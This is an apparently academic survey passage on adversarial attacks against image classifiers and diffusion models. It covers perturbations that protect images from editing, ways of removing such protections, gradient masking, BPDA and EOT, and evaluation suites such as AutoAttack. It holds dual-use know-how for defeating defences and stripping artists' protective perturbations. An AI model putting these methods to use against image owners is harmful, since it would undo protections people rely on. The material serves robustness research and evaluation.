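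They ran PGD on the noise-prediction loss at budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, edited the perturbed images with SDEdit, and compared the quality of these edits with that of edits made to clean images. One of their measures was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a distance between two sets of images, which is higher here when the edits are spoiled. At 16/255, the FID rose from 44 to 225 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 109 to 110 for a pixel-space model. The starting values depend on the images and on how much a model alters them, so only the change within each model is informative. They also tried an improved targeted attack and PhotoGuard's attack on the whole editing process, and neither succeeded on pixel-space models.

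One plausible reason is the noise that SDEdit adds. On the noise schedule described earlier, an edit that starts at step 500 of 1,000 multiplies the image by about 0.28 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.96. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, a budget of 16/255 allows each value to change by up to 0.125. The multiplication reduces that change to 0.035, about 1/27 of the noise's standard deviation. If a latent representation had moved ten times as far, on a comparable scale, the remaining change would be 0.35, more than a third of the noise's standard deviation.

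This calculation makes robustness plausible but doesn't establish it, because it takes each value separately. The noise is independent from pixel to pixel, but an attacker can coordinate changes across a whole image, and a network may well respond to a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels.

Xue and Chen concluded that diffusion models are much more robust than people had assumed. But the attacks in their original comparison came from work on latent models, where the loss only had to produce a gradient that disturbed the encoder. The same loss may not produce effective attacks on pixel-space models, which have no encoder. In the later workshop version, they report that adaptive attacks designed for pixel-space models also failed. This makes their conclusion more convincing, though a better attack might still overturn it.

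The DeepFloyd IF test also favoured the model by leaving it a clean copy of the content. The system's second stage enlarges a 64-by-64-pixel picture to 256 by 256, using the small picture as a guide, and the attack changed only the large image.

### An attack designed for pixel-space models

Shih, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, designed a better attack, AtkPDM. The denoiser in the pixel-space models they attacked is a U-Net, which first compresses its input and then expands it. They reasoned that its most compressed layers, the middle block, represent what the picture shows, so an attacker should disturb those and ignore the noise prediction. AtkPDM adds noise to both the original and the perturbed image, passes them through the U-Net, and pushes the two sets of middle-block features apart.

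To measure how far apart they are, it treats each set of features as a Gaussian distribution and computes the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two. For a single feature with means μ and μ′ and standard deviations σ and σ′, the square of this distance is

(μ − μ′)² + (σ − σ′)².

The attack also limits a second distance of the same kind, computed on the features of an ordinary image classifier, to keep the perturbed image looking like the original. When that distance exceeds its limit, the attack moves the image back until the distance is within the limit again. A variant, AtkPDM+, searches among the latent vectors of a VAE and decodes the result, which gives more natural-looking perturbations. The attacker supplies this VAE, and the model under attack doesn't use it.

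They tested three pixel-space models, trained on images of churches, cats and faces, using 30 test images for each model. The attacks had full access to the weights, and the edits started at step 500. The table shows how similar the edit of the perturbed image is to the edit of the clean one, according to CLIP, a network that represents images and text in a common form. Lower numbers mean a more successful attack. Diff-Protect is Xue and colleagues' method that lowers the noise-prediction loss.

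| Attack | Churches | Cats | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Diff-Protect | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| AtkPDM | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| AtkPDM+ | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

The two older attacks barely affected the edits, as Xue and Chen had found, but AtkPDM clearly did. It also changed the images less visibly. The structural similarity between the perturbed and original images, which is 1 for identical images, was 0.56 to 0.75 for AtkPDM and 0.25 to 0.48 for the older attacks. AtkPDM+ raised this to between 0.81 and 0.83 but affected the edits less than AtkPDM did. On cats, it disturbed the edits hardly more than Diff-Protect did.

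Xue and Chen limited every pixel to a change of at most 16/255, while Shih and colleagues limited a distance between classifier features, which puts no fixed limit on any single pixel. AtkPDM's perturbations may therefore lie outside the set that Xue and Chen tested. Shih and colleagues also report peak signal-to-noise ratios, which normally show the average change per pixel. But these ratios stay near 28 decibels, a change of about 4% of the range, even for pairs of edits that their other measures rate as almost completely different. The ratios are probably miscalculated, so they cannot be used to convert one limit into the other.

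The measures differ too. FID compares whole sets of images, so it might hardly change if every edited cat turned into a different but equally convincing cat. Comparing the edits pair by pair would show that change. Xue and Chen also used some pairwise measures, but their most striking numbers are based on FID.

Shih and colleagues showed that perturbations can mislead some pixel-space models while changing the image's appearance only slightly. Whether a pixel-space model can withstand every perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 remains an open question.

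Pixel-space models seem harder to attack than latent ones. Shih and colleagues also ran AtkPDM on a latent diffusion model, and the similarity of the edits fell to between 0.44 and 0.52, well below the range for pixel-space models. AdvDM lowered it nearly as much, to between 0.47 and 0.53. So the choice of attack made little difference on the latent model but a large one on the pixel-space models.

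The exception is DeepFloyd IF, which Shih and colleagues also tested. On this model, Diff-Protect spoiled the edits more than AtkPDM+ did, with a similarity of 0.79 against 0.86, but its perturbations were much more visible. An older attack can therefore have some effect on a pixel-space model if the person applying the attack accepts a damaged image.

### Which module is weakest?

In a latent model, an attacker can choose any internal module and push its output away from what it would be for the clean image. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*, did this for eight modules of Stable Diffusion 1.5, maximising

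‖ fᵐ(x + δ, p) − fᵐ(x, p) ‖₂

where fᵐ is the output of module m and p is the text prompt. They used 100 photographs with five prompts each, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, and 15 steps of size 0.01. The table gives the main results. The match with the prompt is a CLIP score, and the last column is the structural similarity to the edit of the clean image. Lower numbers again mean more damage.

| Module attacked | Match with prompt | Similarity to clean edit |
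|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | 34.7 | 1.00 |
| None (random noise added) | 34.2 | 0.20 |
| Encoder | 33.8 | 0.23 |
| Cross-attention | 34.5 | 0.25 |
| Self-attention | 32.4 | 0.11 |
| Feed-forward layers | 31.7 | 0.10 |
| Residual blocks | 29.9 | 0.08 |

The residual blocks, which do much of the image processing inside the denoiser, were the best target on both measures. Cross-attention, which brings in the prompt, was a poor target. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompt dominates there, so changing the image has little effect.

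A low similarity score alone is poor evidence of a successful attack. The edit gives the model enough freedom to turn a slightly different input into a quite different picture, so the similarity fell to 0.20 even in the row for random noise, which was not designed to do harm.

By these numbers, attacking the encoder was hardly better than adding noise. This appears to contradict Xue and colleagues, who found that the encoder was the weak point and the denoiser was robust, but the attacks were different. PhotoGuard pulls the encoding towards a chosen target, whereas Zhang and colleagues pushed it away from its original position in no particular direction, and for only 15 steps. A longer or targeted encoder attack might have done better.

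The module whose output an attacker measures may not be the module that makes the attack possible. A perturbation of the pixels passes through the encoder before it reaches the residual blocks. The encoder may enlarge the perturbation, while the residual-block loss merely selects a more harmful direction. In that case, both papers' findings could be correct. Zhang and colleagues' experiment cannot separate the two effects, because every attack in it changes the pixels of an image that the model then encodes. Shih and colleagues' successful attack on the denoiser's features is better evidence that the denoiser is itself vulnerable, because their pixel-space models have no encoder.

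The ranking of modules also depends on the task. For inpainting, where the model keeps one region of a picture and fills in the rest, attacking the encoder reduced the match with the prompt slightly more than attacking the residual blocks did. Attacking the residual blocks still lowered similarity and image quality more.

An owner who wants to protect an image rarely knows which model an editor will use, so Zhang and colleagues also tested whether perturbations made on one model work on others. Perturbations made by attacking the residual blocks of version 1.5 worked about equally well on version 1.4. On version 2.1, they lowered the match with the prompt from 32.0 to 28.5, nearly as much as perturbations made on 2.1 itself, which lowered it to 28.0. But perturbations made on 2.1 lowered the score of 1.5 only from 34.7 to 33.9, close to the effect of random noise. Perturbations from the three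 versions also had little effect on InstructPix2Pix, an editing model with a different structure.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that version 2.1 inherited the weaknesses of the earlier versions and added new ones. The results fit this, but another explanation may be that perturbations made on 2.1 were too specific to that model, and three versions are not enough to establish a trend. An owner who tested a perturbation only on 2.1 would have thought it effective, even though it gave almost no protection against the older versions.

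Perturbations transferred better between prompts. A perturbation made for one prompt also spoiled edits of the same image that used a similar prompt, so the image's owner does not need to guess the exact wording.

### Attacking a model that learns from the images

Imitating a style or a face usually involves more than one edit. In personalisation, a user trains an existing model further on a few pictures of a person or in a particular style. The perturbation then has to keep working as the model's weights change. Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) designed an attack for this case in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*. The h-space consists of the features of the U-Net's middle block, which Shih and colleagues also disturb.

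The HAAD attack imitates the training it is meant to disrupt. At each step, it slightly changes only the middle block's weights to lower the noise-prediction loss on the current perturbed image, as a user personalising the model would. It then slightly changes the perturbation to raise the loss, and clips it to an ℓ∞ budget. A variant, HAAD-KV, trains only the parts of the middle block's cross-attention that link the prompt to the image. It updates about 0.05% as many parameters as HAAD but protects images better, with the best result in 10 of 12 comparisons across faces and artworks.

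AdvDM, the noise-prediction attack that spoils edits on Stable Diffusion, does not reliably protect photographs from someone who trains the model on them. One measure in these tests scores how closely the generated faces match the real person, so a lower score means better protection. With one common personalisation method, the score was 0.69 for unprotected photographs and 0.76 for those protected with AdvDM, so by this measure the protection made the imitation slightly better. With another method, AdvDM lowered the score, but only from 0.69 to 0.67.

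The older protections are also weaker against some editing methods. Inversion-based editing runs the model's deterministic steps backwards to find the noise from which the model would generate a given photograph, then starts the edit from that noise instead of adding random noise to the photograph. *DIA* cites earlier findings that AdvDM and PhotoGuard are much less effective against this kind of editing because neither takes the inversion into account, and it proposes an attack on the inversion itself.

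### When someone processes the protected image

Anyone who downloads a protected image may process it before using it, deliberately or not. Zhang and colleagues tested geometric changes, compression and added noise against their attack on the residual blocks. Geometric changes raised the score for matching the prompt from 29.9 to 33.8, close to the 34.7 of a clean image. Compression and noise raised it only to about 30.8. Testing compression alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the perturbation withstands processing in general.

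Shih and colleagues report that AtkPDM+ lost almost none of its effect after cropping, compression and an attempt to remove the perturbation with a latent diffusion model. However, Xue and Chen had already found that latent models are poor at removing protections, because the perturbations transfer from one latent model to another. Pixel-space models did much better in their tests, removing the perturbations of every protection method tried, including Glaze, and the cleaned images could again be used for editing and imitation. Purification defences for classifiers work in a similar way. AtkPDM+ might survive cleaning by a pixel-space model, since it was designed to mislead one, but none of the three tests it passed used such a model.

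More recent work suggests that removing protections does not require specialised tools. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image models can do it, and that in a user study on Mist the resulting images kept their quality and style. The researchers then tried to build protections that accounted for their removal method, using two protection pipelines, and failed both times. This is discouraging for artists, but two failed attempts do not rule out a protection that works.

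Protections against imitation need the same kind of testing as defences for classifiers, according to *New Findings Show All Major Art Protection Tools Are Vulnerable*, which found that simple adaptive methods greatly reduced their effectiveness. The developers of most of the protections tested had claimed that their tools withstood changes to the image, but such claims cover only the changes they tried. Likewise, withstanding one attack does not show that a classifier's defence will withstand others. Failure is worse for the owner of an image than for the operator of a classifier, who can replace a failed defence. Copies of a published image keep the old perturbation, and anyone who has one can wait for a better way to remove it.

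## Why does one attack give only an upper bound on robust accuracy?

An attack can fail even when a harmful perturbation exists, so testing with the wrong attack can miss most of a model's weakness. One attack on a VAE-GAN produced 85 convincing zeros out of 100, while another produced only 5. For classifiers, a short derivation shows that accuracy under one attack cannot be lower than robust accuracy.

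### From a failed attack to an inequality

Take n test images xᵢ and the set S of allowed perturbations. Let C(xᵢ + δ) be 1 if the classifier labels the perturbed image correctly and 0 if it does not. Robust accuracy is then

R = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over δ in S of C(xᵢ + δ).

The minimum is 1 only if the label stays correct under every allowed perturbation. An attack a picks one perturbation a(xᵢ) from S for each image, so the tester measures

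Rₐ = (1/n) · Σᵢ C(xᵢ + a(xᵢ)).

The minimum over a set is never larger than the value at one of its members. Each term in the first sum is therefore at most the matching term in the second, so R ≤ Rₐ. The two are equal only if the attack finds a harmful perturbation for every image that has one.

The inequality holds when both accuracies are measured on the same test images and the perturbations stay within S. The original label counts as correct, even for perturbed images that people also mislabel. If the classifier makes random choices, the tester also has to exclude attacks that succeed through a lucky random draw.

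Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that accuracy under attack can only err on the high side, whereas accuracy on a random test set may be too high or too low but is right on average. They call the size of the error under attack the model's obscurity to that attack. It generally can't be computed directly, but any further drop in accuracy under a stronger attack gives a minimum for it.

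One defence that Uesato and colleagues tested cleans images with a neural network before classifying them. It scored 75% on ImageNet at 2/255 under perturbations computed for the classifier alone. When they ran ordinary PGD through the cleaning network and the classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%. The first estimate was 75 points too high because the attack had left out the cleaning network.

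### Ten images and two attacks

Suppose a classifier labels images 1 to 8 of a ten-image test set correctly and gets 9 and 10 wrong, so its ordinary accuracy is 80%. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 4, leaving images 5 to 8 correct, so its accuracy under attack is 40%. Attack B fools it on images 3 to 7, leaving images 1, 2 and 8 correct, so its accuracy under that attack is 30%.

A tester who keeps the worst result for each image counts the classifier as fooled on images 1 to 7. Only image 8 is classified correctly under both attacks, so the estimated robust accuracy is 10%. Reporting only the stronger attack, B, would have overstated robust accuracy by at least 20 points.

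Carlini and colleagues recommend this worst-case count for each image, but add that the strongest single attack often gives nearly the same result. The gap is large here because A and B mostly succeed on different images.

The combined figure of 10% is still an upper bound, because A and B may both have missed an allowed perturbation of image 8 that causes a wrong label. Robust accuracy is 0% if such a perturbation exists and 10% if none does.

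### Comparing two models

Suppose one model scores 17% under an attack and another scores 1%. The first model's true robust accuracy lies between 0% and 17%, and the second's between 0% and 1%, so the first model's could be anywhere from 17 points higher to 1 point lower. The test shows only that the first model resists this attack better. Running the same attack on both models doesn't solve the problem, because an attack can be nearly optimal against one model and useless against another.

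A stronger attack can reverse the ranking of two defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. One was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros before classification. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, in which a classifier trains on perturbed images, and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, about 8/255. Adversarial training without the encoding scored 47%. A better attack reduced the accuracy of the combined defence to 30%, while the 47% for plain adversarial training held up. The encoding had made the classifier easier to fool, but this went unnoticed because it had also made the original attack less effective.

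Sampling adds a separate error if the tester wants to estimate the model's accuracy on new images. This error can go in either direction. With 512 test images and a measured accuracy of 47%, the standard error is √(0.47 × 0.53 / 512), or about 2.2 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about ±4 points. With 10,000 images, it would be about ±1 point. Testing more images reduces the sampling error but not the error from perturbations that the attack misses.

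### Searches that stop too soon

A classifier can defeat FGSM's single step if its loss curves sharply near the image. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that training on single-step perturbations can produce such a loss. This training can succeed either by making the classifier robust or by changing its gradients so that the single step produces weak perturbations.

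They examined an ImageNet classifier that had trained on such perturbations. Single-step perturbations computed from its own gradients caused errors on 26.6% of images, but those computed on a different, undefended network caused errors on 36.3%. The classifier's gradients were larger than those of an ordinary network, so its loss was not flat, but they pointed in a direction unhelpful to the attack. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) traces how the problem develops during training. FGSM and PGD raise the loss by similar amounts early on, but PGD raises it much more by the end.

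PGD can also stop too soon. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-tested a defence that combines several classifiers. Its developers had attacked it with only ten steps. In the re-test, its accuracy was 48% after ten steps and 0% after 100. The re-test used 100 images per model, so a figure near 50% has a margin of about ±10 points, far too little to explain the drop.

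Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although one defence required a million. They also note that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

Adding steps to an attack doesn't help if the step size is wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD with a fixed step size often stops making progress after a few steps, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

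An attack can find an image that fools the classifier and still be recorded as a failure. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last image it had tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier.

### When the loss saturates

The three-pixel classifier from the beginning shows how a tiny change to a classifier can disable gradient attacks. For the image (0.5, 0.4, 0.7), FGSM lowered the score s from 0.5 to −0.1, which changed the label from "cat" to "dog".

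Multiplying the score s by 1,000 does not change its sign, so every image keeps its label and the classifier is exactly as robust as before. But s is now 500, and a computer rounds the probability of "cat" to exactly 1. The gradient of the loss is proportional to 1 minus that probability, so it becomes exactly zero. FGSM and PGD therefore leave the image unchanged, and the tester records that the classifier withstood the attack. The old perturbation would still change the label, because it lowers the score to −100.

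The same thing happens in real networks. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 classifier whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing its raw scores by a constant changed none of its predicted labels but made PGD much more effective.

Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains a classifier in a way that saturates its last layer. Pintor and colleagues reproduced 95% accuracy under the original attack, then reduced it to 1% by computing the attack's loss from the raw scores instead of the probabilities.

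### Gradient masking, BPDA and EOT

These saturated classifiers are cases of gradient masking, meaning that their gradients are useless to an attacker even though harmful perturbations still exist. Masking can arise by accident during training, as with single-step adversarial training, or it can result from a defence's design. Athalye and colleagues call masking by design "obfuscated gradients" and found it in seven of the nine defences they re-tested. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, staying within each defence's own threat model.

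One source of masking is a component that is hard to differentiate. Suppose the three-pixel classifier, with its original score, first rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. A small change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the derivative of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, and so is the gradient the attacker computes.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets around this by using a stand-in for the difficult component when computing the gradient. Let g be the rounding step and f the rest of the classifier. Since g(x) is close to x, the attacker treats its derivative as 1:

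∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

The attacker still runs the real rounding step to compute the classifier's output. In the example, the image (0.5, 0.4, 0.7) is already rounded, so BPDA gives the same gradient as before, and the resulting image (0.4, 0.5, 0.6) still fools the classifier.

For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced the jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so BPDA often takes more steps than ordinary PGD. Using the stand-in to compute the output as well would be simpler, but it worked much worse or not at all against the defences they tried it on, because the attacker is then attacking a different classifier.

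Randomness is another source of masking. Some defences shift or resize an image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random choice may be wrong for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradients over k random transformations tⱼ:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ f(tⱼ(x)).

One defence randomly rescaled each image and added a random border. Its developers tested it with an attack that used a fixed set of combinations of sizes and borders, which left an accuracy of 32.8%. They considered a broader attack computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew new combinations at every step of their attack and reduced the accuracy to 0%, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

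The remaining source is a long chain of computations, which can shrink the gradient almost to zero or make it enormous. This often affects defences that run an optimisation loop before classifying an image. An attacker can use BPDA to skip the loop when computing the gradient, or search directly among the images that the loop would leave unchanged.

The table compares the developers' estimates with those from re-tests by Athalye and colleagues. Image quilting rebuilds a picture from patches of clean images, and PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace a picture with a more probable one nearby. The datasets and budgets differ between rows, so only the two figures within each row are comparable.

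| Defence | Obstacle for the attacker | Developers' estimate | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | Hard to differentiate | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Hard to differentiate | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and borders | Randomness | 33% | 0% |
| Image quilting and similar methods | Randomness, hard to differentiate | Over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Long chain of computations | 46% | 9% |
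| Defense-GAN | Long chain of computations | 99% | 55% |

A failed evaluation doesn't prove that the idea behind a defence is worthless. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which describes stronger attacks on thirteen later defences, states that some versions of the same techniques may improve robustness.

### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a GAN only on clean images, so its generator G should be unable to reproduce an attacker's changes. For each input x, the defence looks for the random vector z whose generated image is closest:

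minimise over z: ‖ G(z) − x ‖₂².

It takes 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting points and passes the best generated image to the classifier in place of x.

On MNIST, one classifier labelled 99.7% of clean digits correctly. Without the defence, its accuracy fell to 22% under FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and to 14% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that works. Defense-GAN kept it at 98.8% and 98.9% respectively. Samangouei and colleagues attributed this partly to the optimisation loop, because an attacker has to pass the gradient back through all 200 steps. With only 25 steps, accuracy under FGSM was 94.7%. They took this difference as evidence that a longer loop makes the defence more robust, but it would also appear if a longer loop only hid the gradient better.

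Their own tables contain a stronger sign of masking. An attacker with full access to a classifier should do at least as well as one without it. But at the same budget of 0.3, the same classifier's accuracy was 98.8% under white-box FGSM and only 91% to 93% under black-box FGSM, which computes perturbations on a substitute network. The other three classifiers they tested on MNIST showed the same pattern.

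Athalye and colleagues attacked the defence in two ways. They first searched the images that the generator can produce for one that was close to the original digit but fooled the classifier. They succeeded for every digit, with perturbations about one and a half times as large as those needed against the undefended classifier. If Defense-GAN always found the closest generated image, it would leave these images unchanged and its accuracy would be 0%.

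The real defence doesn't search that well. Its loop moved these images slightly, which was often enough to undo the attack. So Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, which runs the real loop but treats its derivative as 1. This reduced accuracy to 55%, with perturbations of Euclidean length up to about 4. The original Carlini–Wagner test had no limit on length, so a larger budget cannot explain the drop from 98.9%.

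The 55% figure is also an upper bound, because a better attack on the real loop might lower it. The 0% figure applies only to an idealised version of the defence. Despite these results, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the original claim, describing Defense-GAN as consistently effective against different attacks. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to quote a defence's accuracy under the strongest known attack, even if the original paper reported a higher figure.

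### Checks that expose a failed attack

An attacker with more options can always fall back on the old ones, so having more options should never make an attack less successful. Carlini and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues recommend several checks based on this principle:

- An iterative attack such as PGD should fool at least as many images as a single-step attack. If FGSM does better, PGD is probably stuck or badly configured.
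- Accuracy should fall as the budget grows, and reach zero when the budget is unlimited, because the attacker could then replace the image with one from another class. Even an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image the same solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing there.
- Black-box attacks should not beat white-box attacks, either overall or on more than a few individual images.
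- Random search should not find harmful perturbations where a gradient attack finds none.
- Doubling the number of steps should not noticeably increase the success rate.

Thermometer encoding had failed the black-box check in its developers' own tests. Perturbations made on another model lowered its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

Plain adversarial training passed the same check. Uesato and colleagues attacked a classifier trained this way with a gradient-free method, which estimates how the loss changes by trying many small random changes to the image. The classifier's accuracy was 51% under this attack and 47% under PGD. Only 0.2% of images fooled it under the gradient-free method but not under PGD. This is good evidence against simple gradient masking, although Uesato and colleagues call it "far from conclusive".

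Pintor and colleagues turned such checks into six automatic indicators. One flags an attack as unfinished if its best loss is still improving noticeably over the last ten steps. Another samples 100 random points very close to the image and flags the attack if the loss varies by 10% or more, which suggests that the gradient is too noisy to follow. At least one indicator flagged each of seven evaluations that were flawed or that a better attack overturned. None flagged the PGD attacks on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, which reduced accuracy to 0% and 48% respectively.

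An alarm doesn't show how far off the estimate is. Pintor and colleagues also tested six published robust classifiers with no limit on how much the attacks could change an image. The attacks failed on two to five out of ten images for five of the classifiers, and on all ten for the sixth. They concluded that the robustness estimates for all six were unreliable. Fooling images must exist when any change is allowed, so the attacks were searching badly. But an attack may fail far from the original image and still search well within 8/255, so the estimates at that budget may be nearly right.

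Passing the checks is also weak evidence if the attacks can fail for the same reason. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) runs both FGSM and PGD to avoid relying on a single attack. Comparing the two can reveal a problem with FGSM's single step, but both follow the classifier's gradient, so a saturated loss can make both fail. Gradient-free attacks are a more independent check, though Carlini and colleagues warn that these attacks often fail against randomised classifiers.

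*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) measures how badly a straight-line approximation predicts the loss near an image, without comparing attacks. A large error suggests that single-step attacks will fail, but it does not show whether a harmful perturbation exists.

No combination of these checks can turn an upper bound into an exact value. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which find known kinds of bugs without proving that a program has none. Carlini and colleagues expect that some completely ineffective defences would satisfy every item on their own checklist.

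## Which sets of attacks are used instead, and what do they still miss?

Many of the evaluations failed for ordinary reasons, such as a badly chosen step size or a loss that saturates. To avoid these problems without having to study each defence, Croce and Hein run several different attacks with the same settings on every defence. Their set, AutoAttack, became the standard test for image classifiers. It contains two versions of an improved PGD, an attack called FAB that looks for the smallest harmful perturbation, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

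### A step size that adjusts itself

Auto-PGD, the improved PGD, asks the tester only for the total number of steps. It starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other, and halves it when progress slows. In a run of 100 steps, the checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves the step size if either condition holds:

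- Fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The highest loss so far has not risen since the last check, and the step size stayed the same at that check.

After halving the step size, the search resumes from the best image found so far. The large early steps explore the whole allowed set, and the smaller later steps refine the best image.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 classifiers. With the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for training classifiers, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 classifiers. On most of the others, ordinary PGD worked best with the largest step size. Croce and Hein suspect that these classifiers mask their gradients, because PGD with such large steps behaves rather like a random search.

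### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

One version of Auto-PGD in the set uses the cross-entropy loss, which saturates if a classifier's raw scores, or logits, are very large. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Let z_y be the raw score of the correct label, and let z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ be the highest and third-highest scores of all. Then

DLR(x, y) = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ ).

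The numerator is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. The loss is negative when the classifier is right and positive when it is wrong.

Suppose the scores are 5, 3 and 1, and the first label is correct. The loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 gives −2,000/4,000, which is still −0.5. The factor cancels for any image, so the gradient doesn't change either. With cross-entropy loss, the same multiplication makes the gradient vanish, as it did for the three-pixel classifier.

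Earlier attacks used the numerator of the DLR loss alone as their loss, but it still depends on the scale of the scores. In Croce and Hein's comparison, attacks using the numerator alone left accuracy up to 21 points higher than attacks using the DLR loss, and never more than 5 points lower.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the DLR loss, which steers the input toward one chosen wrong label at a time. AutoAttack runs this attack once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them. For one classifier, accuracy was 48% under the untargeted form and 36% under the targeted form.

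### FAB and Square Attack

PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed budget, while FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The tester then checks whether that perturbation fits the budget. At each step, FAB treats the boundary between the correct label and a target label as flat and moves towards the nearest point on it.

The three-pixel classifier does have a flat boundary. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε lowers its score of 0.5 by at most 6ε, so the label can first change at ε = 0.5/6, or about 0.083. Multiplying the score by 1,000, which disabled FGSM and PGD, would not affect this calculation, because 500/6,000 gives the same ε.

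Square Attack uses only the classifier's scores, so masked gradients don't affect it. It changes a randomly chosen square of the image, keeps the change if it brings the classifier closer to an error, and repeats this up to 5,000 times. But on an image with thousands of colour values, a random search can easily miss a perturbation that a gradient-based attack would have found.

### The worst result for each image

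AutoAttack runs the four attacks in turn, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed on. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. The table shows the percentage accuracy of five CIFAR-10 classifiers at about 8/255. Bilateral adversarial training perturbs the labels as well as the images, and Jacobian regularisation shapes a classifier's gradients during training. K-winners-take-all sets all but the largest values in each layer to zero.

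| Classifier | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Developers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 26.9 | 66.9 |
| Different training loss | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 15.5 |
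| k-winners-take-all | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

Every attack except Auto-PGD with the DLR loss fails badly on at least one classifier. FAB did not fool the k-winners-take-all classifier on any image, and the cross-entropy attack left 89.5% accuracy on a classifier that two other attacks reduced to zero. When all the attacks work, combining them lowers accuracy by at most 2.2 points more than the best single attack in these rows. A varied set is useful mainly because it protects against the failure of any one attack.

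Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published classifiers that make no random choices. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers, including eight with a drop of more than 30. The exception scored 0.03 points higher than reported, and its developers had restarted PGD 180 times. Some of the original figures came from only part of the test set, so sampling may explain differences of a point or two, but it can't explain the large ones. Several defences whose developers had reported better results than plain adversarial training were clearly worse than it under AutoAttack.

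Croce and Hein also tested randomised classifiers, averaging each gradient over 20 random draws as in EOT. All nine results were lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

On all nine MNIST classifiers in the main test, Square Attack did at least as well as each white-box attack. By the usual checks, this suggests that gradient attacks search poorly on these classifiers and that a stronger attack might lower the figures further.

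### RobustBench's rules

The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack to compare defences. Croce and colleagues run the test themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures, and they exclude three kinds of classifier on which standard attacks tend to fail:

- **Zero gradients.** A classifier that rounds its input, for example, usually needs BPDA with a stand-in chosen for that particular component.
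- **Random choices.** Randomness makes gradients noisy, and it also blurs what counts as an error. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a randomised classifier, built on a VAE, that mislabelled some unperturbed images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could simply submit the same image until it failed.
- **An optimisation loop at test time.** Computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or very expensive.

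These rules exclude thermometer encoding, random resizing and Defense-GAN. They also exclude purification with a randomised diffusion model, whose robustness AutoAttack tends to overestimate. The exclusions make the comparison more reliable, but a defence's absence from the leaderboard is not evidence against it. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard and say they will relax them once a reliable standard test exists.

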